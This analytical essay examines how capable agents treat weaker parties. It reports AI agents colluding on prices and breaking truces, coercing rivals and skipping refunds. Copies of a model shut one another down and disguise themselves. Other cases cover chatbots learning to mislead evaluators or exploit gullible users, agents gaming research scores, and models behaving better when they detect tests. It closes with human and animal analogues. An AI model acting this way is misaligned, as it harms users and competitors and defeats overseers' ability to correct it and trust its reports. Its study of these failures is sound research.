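According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three agents charge at least $2.15 for drinks bought for $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers split the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per bottle the group sells. A seller that takes every customer at $2.14 earns 64 cents per bottle, nearly three times as much, until its rivals respond.

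These swings suggest that the details of a model's training affect its conduct more than its general ability does. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a researcher named Shevlin said that models usually behave well because of the last stages of their training. The report itself concluded that nothing intrinsic makes them behave well. If that is right, developers have considerable control over a model's behavior, but good conduct in one model is weak evidence that the next will behave well.

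It is also hard to tell good conduct from a lack of skill. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and agreed to pay suppliers roughly twice as much. A model that misses a bad deal when it is the victim may also miss chances to exploit others. But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation for good behaviour, since GPT-5.5 behaved well and was also good at the business.

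The counts of broken truces are also hard to compare, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break, and the reported totals don't include how many each model made. Fable 5, for instance, sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs checked whether this volume explained Fable 5's collusion and found that the share of its emails about coordinating with rivals was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

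In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

### Making a rival weaker

Agents in the July Arena knew their rivals were AIs, but every agent went by a human name, so none knew which model it was facing. An agent could judge a rival's strength only from the rival's actions. This makes the Arena a poor test of how a stronger model treats one it knows to be weaker, though it does show how models behave once they see a chance to gain an advantage.

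Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock as a wholesale customer, and then to dictate the competitor's prices. It described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs had already found several earlier Claude models using their control of supplies in this way.

A rival that buys its stock from Fable 5 may be as intelligent as before, but it now depends on Fable 5 too much to start a price war with it. Fable 5 arranged this drop in the rival's k. The earlier sections mostly treated a partner's weakness as something the stronger agent finds, but a capable, profit-seeking agent may also create it, and could do so through sales that each look voluntary and even helpful.

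Opus 4.8 lacked this kind of ambition, but it still used its advantages. When one rival dropped out of a price-fixing scheme, Opus 4.8 warned that it and another agent had far larger reserves and that the rival would run out of money first in a price war, adding that it didn't want that for anyone. Though politely worded, this was a threat against a poorer competitor, and respect as defined here rules out coercion.

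Customers were weaker than any rival. They could stop buying from a machine, but they couldn't force payment of a refund they were owed. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much it owed. Fable 5's reasoning in a similar situation is more informative. The model concluded that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway.

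That thought raises a problem for all of these results. Lying to imaginary customers, or making false reports as SovSim's kings did, may be closer to bluffing than to dishonesty. But real people are protected from such lies only if the agent can reliably tell them from simulated ones, and if its harmless cheating in simulations doesn't carry over to real situations. The reward-hacking experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt the second condition.

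### Why some agents held back

The models' written reasoning is a rough guide to why they sometimes declined to collude. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined, it wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined, it was usually for a different reason. It described colluding with one competitor as risky and probably against the rules. In another case, it noticed that agents could report one another for unfair behaviour, considered whether it might be reported, decided that price coordination wasn't prohibited, and went ahead.

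Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8's restraint seemed to come from fear of consequences rather than ethics, which is close to compliance under observation. If so, the drop in bad conduct from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would be less reassuring than it looks, because it would depend on someone being able to catch the agent.

Fable 5's behavior was more confusing. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to.

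Andon Labs tentatively suggests that Fable 5 set its limits by how easy the misconduct was to detect, since fraud is easier to detect than a quiet understanding about prices. Or the model may have learned a stronger norm against fraud, because human writing condemns fraud more clearly than price-fixing. Only a norm like that would protect a partner too weak to notice the fraud.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, as with the kings in SovSim, but Anthropic has also analyzed Mythos 5's internal activity. The analysis indicates that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it is aware that they are transgressive. So at least some of these failures don't come from ignorance of what counts as wrong, which fits Carlsmith's point about knowing what honesty is without caring about it.

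### Conflicts between copies

The agents in Vending-Bench were told to compete, but the *System Card* describes an incident in which copies of Mythos 5 turned on each other without being told to. The copies were working on mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes placed them in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limited allowance for using other software. Many of the agents shut down others that were sharing their resources, and some disguised themselves to avoid being shut down.

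Anthropic observed this only once, and some of the agents mistakenly thought a safety filter was shutting them down. Since the agents were copies, the incident can't show how a strong model treats a weak one. It is closer to the fights over scarce apples in the experiment by Leibo and colleagues.

Some agents wrote programs to remove what they regarded as duplicate processes, so they may have treated the other copies as clutter rather than as agents with work of their own. This is an inference from a short description, but it illustrates the difficulty that ozb's critics raised about who counts as an agent.

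Anthropic later deliberately studied conflicts between copies. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Copies of every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

In 120 trials with each model, 98% of Mythos 5's conflicts ended in a truce. But most conflicts between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. Successful agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

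On this measure, capability correlated only weakly with better conduct. Anthropic warns that its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. It describes ability and concern for others as independent.

A truce between copies makes sense even for a purely selfish agent, because each copy can do as much damage as the others. The most interesting cases are some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which an agent locked the others out and later let them back in. The others could do little to it while they were locked out, so fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain why it let them back in. The agent may have cared about their work, followed a norm of fair dealing, or expected a human to read the logs.

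Some copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. But before one such contest, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favour Rust. It reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The other copies were equally capable and could have questioned its choice of measures. A much weaker agent might have accepted the same contest without realising that the stronger one had chosen measures that favoured itself.

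## When the weaker party is the overseer

An overseer differs from the trading partners, peasants and business rivals discussed so far because its judgements also train the agent. When the market agent cheats a trader without being noticed, it keeps the profit from one deal. If the developer who scores the agent also misses the cheating, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely in later deals.

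An overseer who misjudges good conduct can also train the agent out of it. Suppose the agent admits that it broke an agreement, and the overseer gives it a low score because the admission looks like a failure. After enough low scores, even an honest agent would learn to stop admitting what it did. A capability gap between agent and overseer can therefore distort what the agent learns as well as what it later does.

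This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its overseer approves 90% of right answers, 20% of plainly wrong ones and 70% of wrong ones that look right. If the model's mistakes are plain, the overseer approves 55% of its answers. If the model learns to make its mistakes look right, the overseer approves 80%, even though no more of the answers are right. To reach 80% honestly, with its remaining mistakes still plain, the model would have to get about 86% of its answers right. Training on approval rewards both routes, so the model will probably take whichever is easier to learn.

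Some losses never affect the overseer's scores. In Project Deal, people whose agents got them worse prices mostly didn't notice, so training on their ratings could not have taught the agents to get better prices.

### Training on human approval

The best-known test of this worry used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only makes it seem better.

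One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Nobody told the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

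| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

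The models' accuracy hardly improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not getting lazier. After RLHF, the wrong answers had fewer of the flaws that evaluators usually looked for. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The models were small, and people with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers. The evaluators were the weaker party only because they had just a few minutes for each judgement. People overseeing a system that produces far more work than they can read would have the same weakness, even if they could understand any one piece of it.

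Much of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). In the programming task, for example, about 35% of the prompts reached the model with text cut off. A model that receives only part of a problem is unlikely to learn to solve it, so it can gain approval mainly by being persuasive.

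Chandna and colleagues then corrected and reran only one of the three experiments, the question-answering one that used general chatbot ratings. They found no evidence that RLHF taught the model to mislead, and its accuracy appeared to improve greatly. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

I would no longer rely on the percentages in the table. But the original and corrected experiments together fit the calculation above, in which a model that cannot get better at its task can still get better at looking right. This is mildly good news about more capable models, because they can earn approval honestly on more tasks. They would still have an incentive to mislead on tasks they fail, and wherever the overseer would rather not hear the honest answer.

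### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with overseers who don't want the honest answer. The researchers took a small chatbot that already had ordinary safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.)

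In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to hide it. In another, users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist, saying they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or commit violence. They rewarded it for agreeing, and it learned to encourage them. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and carried over to related settings, as narrowly trained behaviors did in the experiments described earlier.

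Real users are seldom all so easy to exploit, so Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when the descriptions no longer said they were gullible.

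Such a small minority is enough because the chatbot gains reward by exploiting these users and, once it can tell users apart, loses no reward with the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in their maze experiments that rare situations may be too few to correct a wrong goal, but here a model that had mostly behaved well learned harmful behavior from a small share of users.

A developer could easily miss this harm. If a model harms only 2% of users, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot also scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

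Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the chatbot look better on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini review the training data and remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led the chatbot to manipulate users in ways that were harder to notice.

Williams and colleagues also trained a chatbot with a user population that was 10% susceptible, and let it write out private reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive them. An agent's claim to care about a weaker party is therefore poor evidence that it does.

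The users were simulated, and their feedback was exaggerated in places. Paid raters would also be harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about who will judge it. More importantly, training directly rewarded the chatbot for exploiting its users, just as it rewarded the learning agents that extorted naive learners. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would do if it had learned entirely from good judges and then encountered a susceptible one.

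### Learning from a weaker teacher

An overseer who makes mistakes may still teach a stronger model well if the model works out what the overseer meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small language models to represent humans and larger ones to represent future systems more capable than humans.

They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps as the usual design in later research. The student's score is the *performance gap recovered*:

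(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests, such as common sense and ethics | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80% |
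| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each teaching a larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations themselves added about 10 to 20 points |

The stronger student models almost always did better than their weaker teachers, which is encouraging because they learned only from the teachers' labels, including the mistakes. But they did worst at predicting what people prefer, the task most like learning to give weight to people's wishes.

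Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. First, a future system trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what humans would say, including their mistakes, whereas their students had not learned to imitate small models. Second, the students had probably seen human solutions to similar tasks in their earlier training, and nobody can provide such examples of superhuman work.

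Too much training on a weak teacher's labels can also undo the benefit. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to copy the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds, in which the main limits are the teacher's quality and overtraining on its labels.

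Even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether the student respects its teacher. Suppose a weak auditor labels trades as fair or unfair, and the market agent learns from the labels until it can spot unfair trades better than the auditor. The agent could use that skill to avoid unfair trades or to pick the ones the auditor will miss, and its score would be the same in both cases.

The score also rewards the student for overruling its teacher. A student that agreed with its teacher on every question would recover none of the gap, and the method that worked best on the language tests encourages the student to trust itself when they disagree. We want this when the student is right and the teacher is wrong. But an overseer trying to stop the student from doing something would want it to listen. Respect in that case might mean explaining the disagreement and accepting the overseer's decision,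 which the score doesn't measure.

### Mistakes the teacher cannot see

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied where students go wrong when they have a second goal. A weak teacher taught each student to prefer harmless answers. Some students were also rewarded for leaning towards harmful answers, and others learned from separate examples to be helpful, which can conflict with being harmless. Yang and colleagues identified the questions each student got wrong only because of its second goal, and counted how many the student's model knew but the teacher didn't. They treated a model as knowing an answer if it was at least 75% confident after training on correct labels.

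This share, called the "deception score" in the paper, was around or above 20% in the first set of experiments, and above 50% in some cases with the weakest teacher. It rose as the student became more capable relative to the teacher.

Part of the rise would occur even if the student's errors were random. A stronger student knows the answers to more questions that its teacher can't answer, and if those questions made up 40% of the test, errors spread randomly across it would give a score of 40%. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions. They took this as a sign that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

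A simpler explanation seems more likely to me. A teacher's labels are hesitant or unreliable on questions it doesn't understand, so they constrain the student less there, and the student follows the competing goal on those questions first. This can happen even if the student knows nothing about its teacher. It also fits the finding that training only on the teacher's confident, correct answers did not lower the score, because the student then gets no guidance on the questions the teacher doesn't understand. Using the teacher to train a model of intermediate ability, which then trained the student, did lower the score somewhat.

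If that explanation is right, the name "deception score" is misleading, but the result is still a concern. A student would misbehave mostly where its overseer can't see, even if it never tried to hide anything, and an overseer who checked only familiar cases would think the student behaves better than it does.

Combining several weak overseers helps less than one might hope. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for simple linear students that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine the student's accuracy. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when the supervisors' largest mistakes are of a type it cannot represent and therefore cannot learn. Li and Cai also show that disagreements between supervisors don't reveal a mistake they all share. Human overseers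 of a much more capable system would probably share many mistakes. The proofs cover only linear students, but they suggest that collecting a limited number of labels known to be correct would help.

### Stronger models as researchers

By 2026, developers were using strong models to work on this problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a small model from an even smaller teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days using methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the Claude agents had recovered 97%.

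Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, tasks it had not been designed for. The 97% result came from two small models. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with its usual training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only that one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the failure doesn't rule out better results later.

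Some agents also departed from the task their overseers had set, which bears more directly on respect than accuracy does. The agents chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared findings and code on a forum. Some tried to raise their scores without learning from the weak teacher, and Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

Fortunately, people could still follow the agents' work well enough to find the violations. But Anthropic warns that later models could produce research that humans find very hard to check. If an agent games its score while its overseers can still catch it, they have little reason to expect it to show restraint when they no longer can.

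The Mythos 5 *System Card* reports that the model recognises some of its own reckless actions as transgressions, so clearer instructions alone may not keep an agent within its authority.

The copies in the previous section that asked a human to settle their conflict are a better example of staying within scope. They handed the decision to an overseer who was probably slower and understood less about the dispute, but who had the right to decide. They may have done this because they respected that right, or only because they expected a human to read the logs.

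### Knowing when a test is a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained the models to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting.

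After training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

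Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly 4% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It would act covertly in 0.4% of tests, a tenth of its rate in real use. A more capable model would presumably recognise more of the tests, so its rate in tests could fall even if it behaved the same in real use.

### Compliance or regard

The models tested by OpenAI and Apollo behaved better when they were aware of being tested, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that they complied because they were being observed. An agent that cared about people would have no reason to behave better in a test. It might even behave worse, as Fable 5 did when it decided that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. One other possible explanation is that signs of a test prompt a model to apply principles that it learned in training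 but often fails to apply.

The chatbot that exploited 2% of its users is harder to classify, because each user was both the partner and the judge. It treated people well if they would punish bad advice, which both reciprocity and compliance under observation predict. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a reviewer partly separated the two roles. The users in the booking setting were as easy to exploit as before, but the chatbot gave up the misconduct that the reviewer could recognise and limited itself to misconduct that the reviewer missed. Compliance under observation predicts this pattern, although the reviewer may simply have filtered which habits the chatbot could learn.

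The encouraging results are equally consistent with regard for others and with compliance. After Chandna and colleagues corrected the experiment, the model learned to give more accurate answers. A model that cared about its users would do that, but so would one that wanted approval and found accuracy the easiest way to get it. Both explanations also fit the students that outperformed their teachers and the copies that called in a human.

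Evidence of regard has to come from cases that the overseer could not check at the time but that someone can check later. The reliable labels that Li and Cai recommend would help if they recorded how the weaker party fared as well as whether the answer was correct. The agent would also have to believe that nobody would ever check, which will be harder to arrange as agents get better at recognising tests.

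## How people and animals treat those who cannot retaliate

Economists have long put people in roughly that position, using small sums of money. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the *dictator game*, which Li and Shirado gave to language models, the recipient cannot refuse and so has no power to retaliate (k = 0 in the earlier model). The players are usually anonymous strangers, so generosity does little for a dictator's reputation.

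### What remains when the recipient cannot refuse

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered an average of 40.4% of the money, and recipients turned down 16.2% of offers. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the recipient would accept it.

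The standard figures for dictators come from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011). It found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money, according to *Taking games* (Flage, 2025).

These two averages come from studies with different rules. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), by Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, compares the games more carefully by including only experiments with similar conditions, such as anonymous players and real money. Ultimatum offers averaged 41.5% and dictators' gifts 25.3%. Correcting for publication bias raised these figures to 42.6% and 30.6%. Removing the recipient's power to refuse therefore reduces the average share given by 12 to 16 percentage points, leaving roughly 60% to 70% of the ultimatum offer.

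Fear of refusal can't explain the giving that remains when the recipient can't refuse, but regard for others may not explain it either. Suppose a dictator values each dollar the recipient gets at w times a dollar of their own. They should then give nothing if w is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. A gift of 28% fits neither case and looks more like the result of a sharing norm or a dislike of large inequalities. A dictator who gives nothing may still have some regard for the recipient. At the usual payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a w of two thirds is enough to keep a player from exploiting a partner who can't retaliate, but a dictator with the same w would give nothing.

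Generosity to the powerless also varies between societies. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates that people in the least developed countries offer 42.5% in ultimatum games, where the recipient can refuse, and give 36.5% in dictator games, where the recipient can't. Chance could explain that gap. In the most developed countries, the estimates are 38.3% and 20.6%. Researchers in richer countries more often work in laboratories, where dictators give less, but gifts still fell with economic development after the analysis adjusted for this. Ultimatum offers varied much less. I take this as a sign that learned norms account for much of how people treat those who can't refuse.

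### More options for the dictator

In the standard dictator game, the dictator can share money or keep it, but cannot take the other player's. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money as well. Every student received $5, and each dictator received another $5 to share or keep. In a further version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail.

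| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In a dictator game, recipients ended up with $6.33 on average when dictators could only give, and $2.52 when dictators could take up to $5. Recipients could not retaliate in either version, and only the dictators' options differed. An AI that gained new powers would likewise have new options, even if its values stayed the same.

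List suggests that people judge what counts as decent by the range of choices available. Giving nothing looks selfish when it is the worst option, but moderate when a dictator could take $5 from the other player. Even when they could take money, many dictators stopped short of the most selfish choice. When the money had been earned, 66% neither gave nor took.

The first group contained only 24 dictators, but other studies also support the effect. Engel had reported that an option to take made no significant difference across studies. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated Engel's analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found that the option significantly reduced giving.

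In dictator games, dictators are more generous if the money belongs to the recipient at the start. Across 39 experiments, Flage found that recipients ended up with an average of 35.5% of the money when the dictator had to take from them and 27.5% when the dictator had to give, although the possible final divisions were the same. Results varied between studies, and a few showed the opposite. The average result suggests that a weak party gains some protection if the stronger one recognizes its property.

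Evidence on anonymity is less consistent. In experiments by Hoffman and colleagues in the 1990s, gifts fell by about half when not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. That resembles complying with a norm because others are watching. But Engel's much larger comparison found no significant effect of such secrecy, and neither did the main analysis in *Social preferences across different populations*. Knowing something about the recipient may matter more. Charness and Gneezy found that revealing family names raised dictators' average gift from 18% to 27% but left ultimatum offers unchanged.

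### Does power itself make people selfish?

People who seek power may already be more selfish than others, so observing the powerful can't show what power does to a person. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues assigned power at random. In their first experiment, 162 business students led one or three followers and chose how much everyone in the group would earn. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's earnings by 20, or gain 50 points and lower the follower's earnings by 60. Some leaders also had a harsher option, which gained them 150 points and lowered the follower's earnings by 180.

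Without a harsher option, the estimated chance of an antisocial choice was 39% with one follower and 61% with three. Adding the harsher option raised these figures to 59% and 78%.

In every version the leader gained five points for every six the followers lost. A leader who gave the followers' total loss a fixed weight would choose selfishly if that weight was below five sixths, however many followers there were, so a fixed weight can't explain why choices differed between versions. Bendahan and colleagues attribute the difference to power. But three followers shared the same total loss, so each lost only a third as much as a single follower would, and a leader who thought about individuals could have seen the harm as milder. An AI whose decisions spread small losses across millions of people might excuse them in the same way.

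In the second experiment, which lasted 15 rounds, participants first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the antisocial option. Among leaders who had rejected it, 46.8% of those with low power then avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19.4% of those who had received more followers and later the harsher option. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but they too behaved worse after gaining power.

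The effect of power was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) took up that result and proposed that power increases people's sense of entitlement, especially if they have high testosterone. I would wait for larger independent studies before relying on the testosterone result, since such interactions are easy to find by chance in a sample of 168 leaders.

Some well-known claims about power have failed when other researchers tested them. Many Labs 3 (2016), a project in which about twenty laboratories repeated earlier experiments, found no sign that recalling a time when they had power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that upper-class people behave less ethically, but when Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) delivered envelopes containing money to the wrong Dutch households, rich households returned them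 more often than poor ones.

The better-supported findings come from experiments that gave people real control over others' money, such as the dictator games and Cox, Ostrom and Walker's experiments with kings. The evidence that power quickly changes how a person sees others is weaker. But an hour in a laboratory is very different from years in office, and none of these students had anything close to the sudden power over everyone that worried Wei Dai.

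### A fish that cheats the harmless

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, called clients. In 1996, Alexandra Grutter estimated that one cleaner on the Great Barrier Reef inspects about 2,300 clients and eats about 1,200 parasites a day. Cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. Biting off mucus is a form of cheating that observers can count, because a bitten client visibly jolts.

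In field studies published in the early 2000s, Grutter and Redouan Bshary found that harmless client fish jolted, a sign that the cleaner fish had cheated, more often than predators did. A predator can eat a cleaner that cheats. A harmless client that roams widely can go to another cleaner, while one that lives near a single cleaner can only chase it. A cleaner that has been chased tends to cheat less at the next visit.

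In a laboratory experiment, Gingins and colleagues (2013) varied how strongly cleaner fish preferred a forbidden food and whether eating it ended the meal. The threat of losing the meal made the fish eat the less attractive food only when their preference for the forbidden one was weak. This matches a game-theory model in which a partner needs more power to punish cheating as the temptation to cheat grows.

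Cleaner fish also bite less when other clients are watching. Bshary (2002) described some that stroked small clients with their fins while larger clients watched, then bit the larger ones when they came for cleaning. Their treatment of the weakest fish would have made these cleaners seem trustworthy when they were not.

Cleaner fish deal with strong and weak clients every day, and their species has done so for a very long time. They are therefore a good model for an AI that has trained with partners of every strength and benefited from telling them apart, but they provide less evidence about an AI that has met only equals.

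### Parents and helpless young

Parental care follows a different logic. William Hamilton's rule, from 1964, says that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × B > C,

where C is what the helper loses in offspring of its own, B is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For a parent and its young, r is usually one half. The young's ability to punish or repay appears nowhere in the rule. Helplessness may even increase care, because food or warmth makes the most difference to an infant that would die without it.

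Many animals feed and defend young that could never force them to. In most species, the young never repay the parent. This is the clearest case in nature of the strong reliably looking after the weak. In mammals, this care often lasts for months or years.

But parents give such care mainly to their own young, and may abandon some of them when food is short. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers' commitment to a newborn has also depended on their circumstances, including how much help they could expect.

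The protective drive can also be directed at the wrong animal. A young cuckoo pushes a reed warbler's eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warbler then feeds the cuckoo until it is several times the warbler's size. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) found that the cuckoo's begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks. The warbler evolved to respond to signs of its own young, which nearly always worked until another species evolved to mimic those signs. An AI with an artificial drive to protect humans could likewise end up protecting whatever produced the right signs.

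### Animals and conquered peoples

People's treatment of animals is the most extensive evidence of how intelligent beings behave towards much less intelligent ones. According to figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Few people who eat chickens wish them harm, but they want cheap meat and the chickens cannot retaliate.

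Conquered peoples have often fared terribly too. In 1835, about 900 Māori invaded the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had an old law against killing, and their council decided to keep it and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed about a sixth of them and enslaved the survivors. In Australia, the British took land as if it had belonged to nobody. In Flage's study of dictator games, the dictators left more when the money belonged to the recipient, but a conqueror can decide who counts as an owner.

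Some people have sided with the weak even when they could have profited from exploiting them. The Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas gave up the forced labour of the Indigenous people assigned to him and spent decades campaigning against the system. Spain restricted it in 1542, but withdrew important parts of the reform after colonists rebelled. Las Casas's concern did not at first extend to Africans. He suggested bringing in African slaves to spare the Indigenous population, and later regretted it.

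The British campaign against slavery is stronger evidence. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade, and most had nothing to gain from ending it. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's efforts to suppress the trade reduced its national income by 1.8% a year for sixty years.

Historians have disputed how much of this was altruism. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery once the West Indian colonies had lost much of their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Britain banned the trade. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, winning independence in Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the abolition act of 1833 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. The act compensated slave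 owners with £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Animals have never organised a revolt, so laws that protect them are better evidence of concern for the powerless. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. In 2018, nearly 63% of Californian voters approved minimum space for hens, pigs and calves, though this was likely to make the voters' own food more expensive. But such laws usually make exploitation less cruel rather than end it. People are more willing to stop exploiting animals altogether when they no longer need the product, as most countries did with commercial whaling. We would expect this pattern if people had the slight kindness that Christiano and Soares debated.

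Conquerors differed from the people they conquered mostly in weapons, organisation and resistance to disease. The two groups were equally intelligent, so the conquered could learn their rulers' language, argue with them and eventually acquire the same weapons. Animals can do none of this, so the way humans treat them is a closer, and more worrying, comparison for how a far more capable AI might treat humans.

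### Inborn drives and learned norms

All these comparisons involve evolved creatures. Byrnes attributes human kindness largely to inborn social drives. On his account, older parts of the brain make people feel something when they see others suffer or when others approve of them, and the rest of the brain learns from those signals. He points to psychopaths, who can be intelligent and know their society's rules without caring about anyone. An AI could be intelligent without having these drives, in which case even humanity's poor record would be too optimistic a guide to how it would treat weaker agents.

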